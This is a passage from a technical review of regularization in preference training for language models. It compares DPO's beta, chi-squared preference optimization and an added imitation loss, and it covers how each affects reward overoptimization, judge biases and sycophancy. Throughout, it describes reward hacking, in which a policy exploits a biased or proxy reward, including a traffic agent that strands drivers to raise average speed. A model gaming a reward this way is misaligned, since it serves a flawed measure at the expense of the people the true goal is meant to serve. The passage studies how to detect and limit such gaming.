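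Only two of the 14 probes tested sycophancy, one with a flat-Earth claim and one with bad mathematics. Mistral's average score on them was 1.09 at a beta of 0.0005, −1.81 at 0.001 and 1.56 at 0.002, with no steady trend at higher values. The random seed mattered at least as much as beta. At 0.01, the main run scored 1.25, but five runs with different seeds averaged −0.75. At 0.006, the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.88 for Mistral and about 0.02 for LLaMA.

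The two probes also tended to move in opposite directions as beta changed, so averaging them cancels out much of the change. With so few questions and so much variation between seeds, the sweep doesn't show whether raising or lowering beta makes a model more sycophantic.

Mistral's scores on two questions containing negation changed more steadily, falling from 3.61 at a beta of 0.008 to 2.02 at 0.1. This decline would fit a short run in which a larger beta changes the policy more, although the figures come from one seed.

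Pollanen also reports that the damage from a high beta persists after developers lower it. Policies trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12 on three logic questions, while policies trained for only 200 steps at 0.01 averaged 0.29. But the first group trained for twice as long. A comparison with 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether the high beta or the extra training caused the difference.

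Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used a much larger test. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs for one pass and then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, using the geometric mean. They also measured how far the model's first choice for the opening token was ahead of its second, on the log scale:

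| $\beta$ | Confident errors | Correct answers | Lead of the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% | 3.61 |
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 3.90 |
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 4.07 |

Lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 added 106 confident errors, about 0.5% of the questions. The other two measures also changed steadily, so the trend is probably real. It is less certain that a beta of 0.20 reduced errors below the starting level. The drop was 20 errors, which could be mostly variation between runs, since the paper gives two different results for a beta of 0.10 (1,630 and 1,641).

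Other choices affected the number of confident errors more than beta did. Switching to a different preference dataset at a beta of 0.10 raised the number to 1,718, a larger increase than halving beta produced. Training on the original dataset for eight passes raised it to 2,409. The extra passes gave the gaps more time to grow. A moderate beta slows that growth but doesn't prevent it when each pair has one label.

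Huang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that stops learning from a pair once beta times the gap reaches a ceiling. It produced between 1,591 and 1,599 confident errors at all three values of beta, and they conclude that the method works independently of beta. The ceiling alone doesn't explain why, because it still allows a gap four times as wide at a beta of 0.05 as at 0.20.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about judge bias. Huang and colleagues measured the probabilities the model gave to its answers, while a judge may reward a confident tone. A model can give an answer a probability near 1 without sounding confident.

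### Wanted and unwanted changes

A higher beta also slows the changes that developers want. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the open model gemma-3-12b from using 1,000 overused words and phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Each training example was an unfinished story. The rejected continuation was the first token of an overused phrase, and the preferred one was a plausible alternative.

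One study ran DPO with betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. At the lower values, a language-model judge rated the model's writing markedly worse. At 1.0, the writing score dropped by less than 1%, but suppression of banned phrases fell by 15.9%, to 74.7%.

The labels trained the model to avoid the banned phrases, and the worse writing was a side effect. Raising beta almost eliminated the side effect but preserved most of the reduction in those phrases. A judge's bias toward lists would also be built into the labels, so DPO should learn it much as it learned to avoid the phrases. A beta high enough to protect the writing might therefore still let the policy learn much of the bias.

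Paech and colleagues got a better result with a different method, suppressing 94.4% of the phrases with a loss in writing quality below 1%. The method strongly penalizes changes to tokens outside the comparison and stops increasing a preferred token's lead once it reaches a set margin, neither of which DPO's beta does. However, it needs a list of phrases to remove, which developers don't have for a bias they haven't noticed.

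A simple model from *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) helps explain why beta treats good and bad preferences alike. In this model, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. Some features affect quality, while others are only correlated with winning. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference policy and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between the two responses, the DPO loss for a pair is

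$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta\theta^{\top} \Delta\phi\big).$$

Beta appears in the loss only in its product with $\Delta\theta$. If a set of changes $\Delta\theta$ minimizes the loss at one beta, then halving every change minimizes it at twice that beta, so the proportions between the changes stay the same.

Suppose a judge prefers correct answers in 80% of otherwise equal pairs and answers with lists in 60%. With enough labels and a beta of 0.1, the ideal policy raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 13.9 and of a list by 4.05. With a beta of 1, the increases are 1.39 and 0.405. In both cases, the increase for correctness is about 3.4 times the increase for lists.

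Real training may not preserve this ratio, because a model can learn some features sooner than others and developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. If lists are easier to learn than correctness, they could account for more of the change early in training. Beta would then affect their balance, but not necessarily in the direction the developer wants.

### Testing beta on a known bias

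Researchers could measure beta's effect on judge bias directly by putting a bias of known size into the labels and training at several betas. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built a dataset that would suit this experiment, though their purpose was to test a way of correcting such biases. They signed each response with a first name that suggested the writer's gender and race. Each pair of responses then received four votes from a pool of sixty simulated annotators.

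The annotators had different biases, but on average a favored attribute added about 1.0 to a response's score, equivalent to a 73% preference. Before DPO, the policy was equally likely to sign with either kind of name, and afterward it signed with the favored kind with a probability of 96%.

Ferrara and colleagues reduced this shift by 81% to 95% by adding a separate term for the annotators' bias to the DPO loss. The policy could then fit the votes without favoring the names. The corrected policies moved no further from the reference model than those trained with ordinary DPO, and their answers were no worse. As with the banned phrases, developers must specify the biasing feature in advance.

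The same dataset could test what beta does without a correction. If the average bonus is 1.0 and the names start at even odds, the log-odds formula predicts these results for an ideal policy:

| $\beta$ | Responses with the favored kind of name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.99% |

These predictions are hard to tell apart at low betas because the favored names are already in almost every response. A rarer feature would make the differences clearer. If the reference policy showed the feature in 0.1% of responses, the ideal policy would show it in 0.7% at a beta of 0.5, in 2.7% at 0.3 and in 96% at 0.1.

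None of the sweeps described here began with a judge bias of known size, so beta's effect on such a bias still has to be measured. Researchers would need to record the frequency of the feature the judge favors, the accuracy of the answers and the KL divergence throughout training, because comparing only the final models would mix beta's effect on the bias with its effect on the speed of learning. They could then compare runs at the same accuracy. If the feature were equally common at every beta, raising beta would only be slowing training, much as the KL penalty did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. If the feature were rarer at a high beta, beta would be restraining the bias more than the useful learning.

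## Does chi-squared regularization prevent what KL allows?

Chi-squared regularization can stop a policy from making very rare responses common, even when the judge overrates them enormously. It does much less to limit features that are already common, such as lists. In experiments with language models, it has helped mainly by making training less sensitive to a badly chosen coefficient. When the coefficient is chosen well, the gain over KL regularization has been small.

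### A penalty on the ratio itself

Write $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the density ratio of a response. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $w$ over the policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence averages $w$ itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w(y)-1)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[w(y)] - 1\big).$$

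The factor of one half follows Huang and colleagues in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, though many texts omit it. A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, though not the reverse. The guarantee holds because the average of $\ln w$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $w$, which is $\ln(1 + 2\chi^2)$.

If a policy always shows a feature that started in a fraction $p$ of responses, every response it still writes has a ratio of at least $1/p$ on average, and the lowest possible chi-squared divergence is $(1/p - 1)/2$:

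| Starting frequency | KL divergence in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 500 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 500,000 |
| $10^{-300}$ (one string of 100 random tokens) | 691 | $5 \times 10^{299}$ |

This difference matters most for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with a $t^{-3}$ tail, a policy could raise the judge's average error by 15 while its KL divergence shrank toward zero. Its chi-squared divergence grows instead:

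| Errors above | KL divergence in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 50 million |

A short calculation shows that no other policy can avoid this. Let the judge's error $X$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the reference policy's responses. Weighting those responses by $w$ gives the policy's average, and $w - 1$ averages to zero, so

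$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mu = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)(X-\mu)\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]}\;\sigma = \sigma\sqrt{2\chi^2}.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Mroueh's limit for KL divergence has the same form, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, but it requires light tails, and this one requires only a finite variance. The $t^{-3}$ error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its average by 15 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 150. (The cheapest policy that does it needs about 330.)

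Chi-squared regularization no longer gives this protection when the judge's error has infinite variance. An error with a $t^{-1.5}$ tail still has a finite mean, but a policy can raise that mean by 15 if five in a million of its responses have errors above a million. The policy's chi-squared divergence is then only 0.0125, and the same increase requires even less divergence if the errors are larger.

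### Changing DPO's loss

DPO relies on a formula that expresses the reward through the optimal policy. A similar formula exists for other penalties. If the objective subtracts $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(w)]$ for a convex function $f$, and the optimal policy gives every response some probability, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(w(y)) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. For KL divergence, $f(z) = z \ln z$ and $f'(z) = \ln z + 1$, which leads back to DPO. For chi-squared divergence, $f(z) = \frac{1}{2}(z-1)^2$ and $f'(z) = z - 1$.

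With chi-squared divergence alone, the optimal policy may give a poor response a probability of exactly zero. A mediocre response and a terrible one can then both have $w = 0$, so their probabilities no longer show which has the higher reward, and the formula fails. Huang and colleagues solve this by keeping a KL term in the penalty. The slope of $z \ln z$ falls to minus infinity at zero, so every response keeps some probability. The two derivatives add up to

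$$\phi(z) = z + \ln z.$$

Putting $\phi$ where DPO has a logarithm gives the loss of chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\Big(\text{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(w(y_w)) - \beta\phi(w(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so the true difference between two rewards is never larger than $R$. The clipping keeps the implied difference between $-2R$ and $2R$, a range that includes every possible true difference. Once the implied difference for a pair passes $2R$, that pair stops affecting training. DPO has no such stopping point when each pair has a single label. The KL term can have a smaller weight than the chi-squared term without changing the guarantee, as long as the weight is positive.

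The extra $z$ in $\phi$ limits how much more likely any response can become at the optimum. Some response must have a ratio of 1 or less, because the ratios average to 1 under the reference policy, so its $\phi$ is at most 1. No other response can exceed its reward by more than $R$. For a response with a ratio above 1, it follows that

$$w \le w + \ln w \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

With KL regularization alone, a response can become at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely. For $R = 1$ and a beta of 0.1, $\chi$PO limits the increase to a factor of 11, while DPO allows a factor of 22,000. At a beta of 0.05, the limits are 21 and 485 million. Both penalties let a response become less likely by a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$.

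The same beta therefore restrains $\chi$PO much more than DPO. If a judge prefers lists in 60% of otherwise equal pairs and lists start in 5% of responses, ideal $\chi$PO at a beta of 0.1 ends with lists in 18%, compared with 75% for DPO. As with IPO, raising DPO's beta would give the same result, so a fairer comparison gives both methods the same final frequency of lists. That requires a beta of about 0.022 for $\chi$PO:

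| Starting frequency | Judge's preference | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\chi$PO, $\beta = 0.022$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 5% | 1.7% |
| One in a million | 80% | 51% | 0.006% |

The bottom row could represent either an absurd exploit or an excellent answer that the model almost never produces, and $\chi$PO limits both. For the excellent answer to make up half of all responses, a developer would have to lower $\chi$PO's beta to about 0.000003, and at that beta every response would contain a list.

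### Pessimism and coverage

Holding back rare responses makes sense even if some are excellent, because the training data contain little information about them and their estimated rewards could be badly wrong. Pessimism means treating such responses as if they were worse than estimated.

Chi-squared divergence measures how much those errors could matter. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of $s$ over the reference policy's responses. By the limit above, a policy can gain at most $s\sqrt{2\chi^2}$ from them, and it loses $\beta\chi^2$ to the penalty. Whatever its divergence, the net gain is at most

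$$\max_{\chi^2}\big(s\sqrt{2\chi^2} - \beta\chi^2\big) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

So the average true reward of a policy that maximizes the penalized score is at most $s^2/(2\beta)$ below the reference policy's. With $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 0.05. KL regularization has no such limit that depends only on $s$.

Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for $\chi$PO. Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses in $n$ comparisons, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. Let $J$ be the average true reward and $\hat\pi$ the trained policy. For any policy $\pi^*$ that a developer wants to match, a suitable beta gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

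$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = 1 + 2\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent, and $V$ is the largest reward difference that any of them implies. $C(\pi^*)$ measures how poorly the data cover the policy to be matched. It is 20 for a policy that always writes a list if 5% of answers were lists at the start, and one million for a policy that always gives an answer that started with a one-in-a-million chance. Matching the second policy could take 50,000 times as many comparisons as matching the first.

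$\chi$PO has a single-policy coverage guarantee, meaning it does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$, because training might move toward that policy.

The factor $V$ can be very large, because $\chi$PO's loss, like DPO's, doesn't directly limit responses outside the training pairs. A policy that gave half its probability to a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy would have a ratio of 500,000. At a beta of 0.1, the implied reward would be about 50,000, so the guarantee would be useless for any set $\Pi$ containing that policy. In theory, a developer could remove all these policies from $\Pi$ before training, but Huang and colleagues concede that this may be difficult.

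Another version, which trains a reward model first and then penalizes the policy's own responses, removes the dependence on $V$. The proof uses a cap on the penalty for any single response. The cap is harmless when rewards are bounded, but with unbounded heavy-tailed scores, a large enough error would outweigh the capped penalty and bring back the original problem.

The result has two further limits. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows from 7.4 at $R = 1$ to 22,000 at $R = 5$, because labels give little information about the size of a reward difference when one response almost always wins. The guarantee also requires preferences that a reward function can represent. If a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the best policy.

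### An example where no beta rescues DPO

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with four responses. The reference policy produces A with probability $1/2$, B and C with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has a reward of 0. One of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, and only the comparisons can show which.

Suppose B is the good one. For large $n$, there is a 13% chance that none of the $n$ comparisons contains B or C. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. It should still be possible to do about as well as always writing A, which is in most of the comparisons.

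With $n = 100$ and a beta of 0.1, DPO assigns 60% of its probability to C, the worthless response. Its average reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. A, the best response in the data, also becomes less likely than it was at the start. With the same mistaken rewards, $\chi$PO assigns only 3% to C and 93% to A, for an average reward of 0.47.

Raising DPO's beta to 0.22 would largely fix this, as DPO would then write A 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which a high beta does badly. The reference policy writes each of the four responses as often as before, but now A has a reward of only $\ln 2/(2 \ln n)$ and the others have a reward of zero. DPO needs a small beta to learn such a slight preference. With a beta of $1/(2\ln n)$ or more, it writes A at most two thirds of the time on this prompt, and with any lower beta it fails on the first prompt.

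If each prompt comes up half the time and $n$ is one million, the best beta for DPO leaves it 0.0057 short of always writing A. $\chi$PO with a beta of 0.001 falls short by 0.00006. DPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln n$, so halving it would take a trillion comparisons. Adding an imitation loss to DPO doesn't help on this example either.

The example proves that $\chi$PO's advantage isn't just a matter of tuning beta. But it was designed to defeat DPO, with rewards that change with $n$ and ties resolved against DPO, and the losses at the best beta are small. It doesn't show how often this problem occurs in real preference data.

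### Results on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the TL;DR summarization dataset, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three seeds, with standard errors:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
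| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the usual DPO settings, a beta of 0.05 and one pass, there was no clear difference between $\chi$PO and DPO. $\chi$PO did much better when training ran longer or beta was too small, and at a beta of 0.005 DPO's summaries almost never won. $\chi$PO didn't remove overoptimization completely, since its win rate at a beta of 0.05 fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

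The policies trained with $\chi$PO also had much lower KL divergence than those trained with DPO at the same beta. This is expected from the limit on density ratios, but it means that $\chi$PO was under a stronger restraint than DPO in each comparison. A DPO run with a larger beta might have lasted longer too. The table is good evidence that $\chi$PO is more forgiving, but weak evidence that it is better when a developer tunes both methods. Nobody measured whether $\chi$PO's summaries had fewer of the features that GPT-4o favors.

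### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Huang and colleagues attribute reward errors to a lack of data, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow the proxy reward to be wrong for any reason. They require only that its correlation $r$ with the true reward be positive over the behavior of a starting policy, which for language models is the reference policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In one of their examples, a system controls a few cars in traffic and is rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. It learns to stop a car on a highway on-ramp, so highway traffic moves freely while the drivers behind the car wait indefinitely.

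Their main theorem follows from the same inequality as before. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and call them $P$ (proxy) and $T$ (true). The proxy can then be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $U$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U.$$

A policy can raise the average of $U$ by at most $\sqrt{2\chi^2}$, so

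$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{2(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the reference policy writes lists 5% of the time, a policy that always writes them has a divergence of 9.5, so its proxy reward would have to rise by more than 2.6 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement.

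This theorem covers biased judges because a bias only lowers $r$. But a developer can't know $r$ without some measure of true quality, and the definition of reward hacking is too narrow to capture the exploitation of features the judge favors. If a judge favored lists, a policy that slightly improved its answers and put every one of them in a list would not count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with only 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the large model, and training without regularization brought this down to 9.16. These are the median scores over five seeds for part of the range they tried:

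| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

Chi-squared regularization improved on the reference policy over a hundredfold range of coefficients, while KL regularization did so at only two of the nine values tested. Their best scores were close (16.94 and 16.81). When GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' responses with the reference policy's, the median win rates were also close (52.8% and 51.5%), but one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of the time.

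The KL penalty in this comparison is probably weaker than an ordinary one. Laidlaw and colleagues added the $k_3$ estimator, $\ln w + 1/w - 1$, to the PPO loss, where it penalizes the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. But the chi-squared term, $w + 1/w - 2$, includes the correct gradient for chi-squared divergence. The experiment would be more convincing with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward.

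For agents that act over many steps, the choice of divergence may matter less than whether it compares individual actions or the distribution of states and actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose kept the policy close to the starting policy at every step but led to very different blood glucose levels. Penalizing changes in individual doses never improved on the starting policy, while penalizing changes in the distribution of states and doses reduced the patient's health risk by about a third, whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared divergence. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

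### Data from other models

$\chi$PO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. Developers often break this assumption by using public datasets. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. A response can then be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, in which case $\chi$PO will treat its reward as uncertain even though the data contain plenty of evidence about it.

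*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) shows this with three responses. The best one made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy wrote it only once in 4,000 times, and $\chi$PO failed to adopt it. With the paper's beta of 0.001 and a reward advantage of 0.5, even an ideal $\chi$PO policy would write the best response only about 12% of the time, because density ratios are limited.

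Their alternative, PEPO, measures uncertainty by the disagreement between policies trained on different data. It splits the comparisons into two or more parts and trains a policy on each with a loss like DPO's. When generating text, it uses the lowest probability that any policy assigns, which favors responses that are likely under all the policies. PEPO doesn't require knowing where the responses came from, but the proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and responses.

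Barla and colleagues also tested $\chi$PO on larger models than Huang and colleagues did. They trained on UltraFeedback and used AlpacaEval 2 to compare each policy with its starting model, taking the best checkpoint of each run:

| Starting model | $\chi$PO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 76.1% ± 1.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 87.2% ± 1.2 |

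So $\chi$PO can still improve a model considerably when its guarantee doesn't apply. But disagreement between policies is no better at revealing a judge's bias. GPT-4 scored all the responses in UltraFeedback, so every policy in the group learns from the same judge and will tend to share its preference for lists.

### When the labels are biased

The guarantee for $\chi$PO assumes that the labels are random choices based on the true reward. It covers errors from having too few comparisons, which more data reduces. If the judge gives lists a bonus, more data makes the estimate of that bonus more precise but does not remove it.

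*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves results for the case where a fraction $\alpha$ of labels comes from an arbitrary source and may be wrong. A judge that prefers lists in 60% of otherwise equal pairs fits this assumption with $\alpha = 0.2$, because it behaves like a fair judge in 80% of those pairs and automatically picks the list in the other 20%. The method replaces the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so a single wrong label can add at most 1 to the loss.

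The resulting guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \kappa\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ contains the same factors for coverage and reward range as before. The first term shrinks with more data and the second doesn't. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the second term is 0.45 even before multiplying by $\kappa$, so the theorem promises very little about a judge with this bias. Zhou and colleagues believe that a better proof could reduce the dependence on $\alpha$.

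The squared loss also doesn't remove the bias. If the judge picks lists in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, both losses are lowest when the policy's implied preference for lists is 60%. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on GPT2-large with 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, after flipping many of the labels at random. In one setting, it won 67.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.2% for $\chi$PO. In another, it won 60.0%, against 59.8%. This experiment doesn't test judge bias, because random flips make the labels noisier without favoring any particular feature.

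A common feature also stays within $\chi$PO's limits. Always showing a feature that starts at 5% requires a density ratio of only 20, and the limit of $1 + R/\beta$ exceeds that once beta is below about $R/19$. The theory even recommends lowering beta as data accumulate. With no advance knowledge of the policy to be matched, Huang and colleagues set beta in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is sensible when the errors shrink too, but a bias stays the same size. If beta were exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, the judge with the 60% preference would have this effect on an ideal $\chi$PO policy:

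| Comparisons | $\beta$ | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

A developer could keep beta at 0.1 and limit lists to 18%. But if rewards ranged from 0 to 1, no response could become more than 11 times as likely as it was before training, no matter how good it was or how many comparisons supported it.

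## Does adding an imitation loss to DPO hold the policy in place?

Adding an imitation loss to DPO usually stops the preferred responses in the data from becoming less likely, but the rest of the policy's behavior can still change. The added loss has mostly improved quality by a small or moderate amount, and in one case it made results worse. A strong imitation loss can keep a judge's weak bias from spreading, but it also prevents much of the useful learning.

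The added term is the ordinary SFT loss, which raises the probability of given example responses. The examples are usually the preferred responses $y_w$ from the same pairs. Liu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

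The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the SFT loss, which many papers call a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. Unlike the KL penalty in HyPO, this loss needs no new samples from the policy. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets it as a constraint that keeps the average log-probability of the preferred responses above a floor while training minimizes the DPO loss.

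### An example with three responses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy writes A and B 45% of the time each, and C 10% of the time. The data contain a single pair, in which A beat B. The DPO loss is then

$$\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when B has zero probability and A has any probability above zero. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time therefore has zero loss, but its average reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675.

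The SFT loss adds $-\alpha \ln \pi(A)$. Any probability on C now raises the total loss, so the only minimum is a policy that always writes A. This is true for any positive $\alpha$, because moving probability from A to C never lowers the DPO loss.

The imitation loss gives only weak protection if something else, such as generalization from other pairs, pushes the policy toward C. Moving half the probability from A to C raises the total loss by only $0.69\alpha$, whether C is an ordinary answer or a string of random tokens. A KL penalty would be much larger for the random string than for the ordinary answer.

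### From a pessimistic reward to an SFT loss

Liu and colleagues derive the SFT loss from pessimism, by looking for the policy that does best against an unfavorable reward function:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \Big\{ \eta \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big) + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function $r$ on the data, which keeps $r$ consistent with the recorded choices. The rest of the objective favors reward functions that give the policy's responses low scores. If the policy produces a response that appears in no pair, $r$ can score it low without fitting the data any worse. The number $\eta$ sets how much worse the fit may get in exchange for lower scores. The data show only differences in reward, so the objective compares the policy's responses with a baseline,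 such as the preferred responses.

Finding the worst reward function for every candidate policy would be impractical. The second step therefore swaps the two searches, so that the policy responds to the reward function. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the familiar KL-regularized optimum $\pi_r$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_r \Big\{ \eta \big( -\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\ln Z_r(x)] \big) + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}.$$

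The third step is to substitute DPO's expression for the reward, $r = \beta \ln(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z_r$. The $\ln Z_r$ terms cancel, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ becomes the DPO loss. The part of the penalty that still depends on the policy is $-\eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\ln \pi_r]$, which is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses with weight $\alpha = \eta\beta$.

The baseline can be any source of responses that the data cover. If the baseline is the reference policy, the SFT loss equals the swapped divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant. Like GRPO's penalty, the loss then does little to prevent rare new behavior.

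Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the quality of any policy the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. They set both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/N$. Like the shrinking beta recommended for $\chi$PO, these settings don't suit a biased judge, because the bias doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

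### Why the gradient changes direction

For one pair with gap $\rho$, an RPO update moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\big[\beta\sigma(-\beta\rho) + \alpha\big]\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \beta\sigma(-\beta\rho)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

Beta affects the weights of the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses equally, but the SFT loss adds weight only to the preferred response, so it changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

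Adding an SFT loss matters most when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, because DPO alone can then make both less likely. The SFT loss raises the probability of the whole preferred response, including the text it shares with the rejected one. Unlike DPO's gradient, the SFT gradient doesn't shrink as the gap between the two responses grows, so late in training the policy mostly learns to imitate the preferred response.

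### Results on the Zephyr models

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by following the training setups of two public chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used the UltraFeedback dataset and a beta of 0.01 for Zephyr-7b-beta, and a smaller mixture of preference datasets and a beta of 0.05 for Zephyr-7b-gemma. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 for both, so by their formula the SFT loss adds only 1% to DPO's initial push on a preferred response.

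In both series, the log-probability of the preferred responses stayed notably higher with the SFT loss than with DPO alone. The quality scores, all from versions of GPT-4, also favored RPO:

| Test | DPO, beta series | RPO, beta series | DPO, gemma series | RPO, gemma series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench, from 1 to 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
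| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
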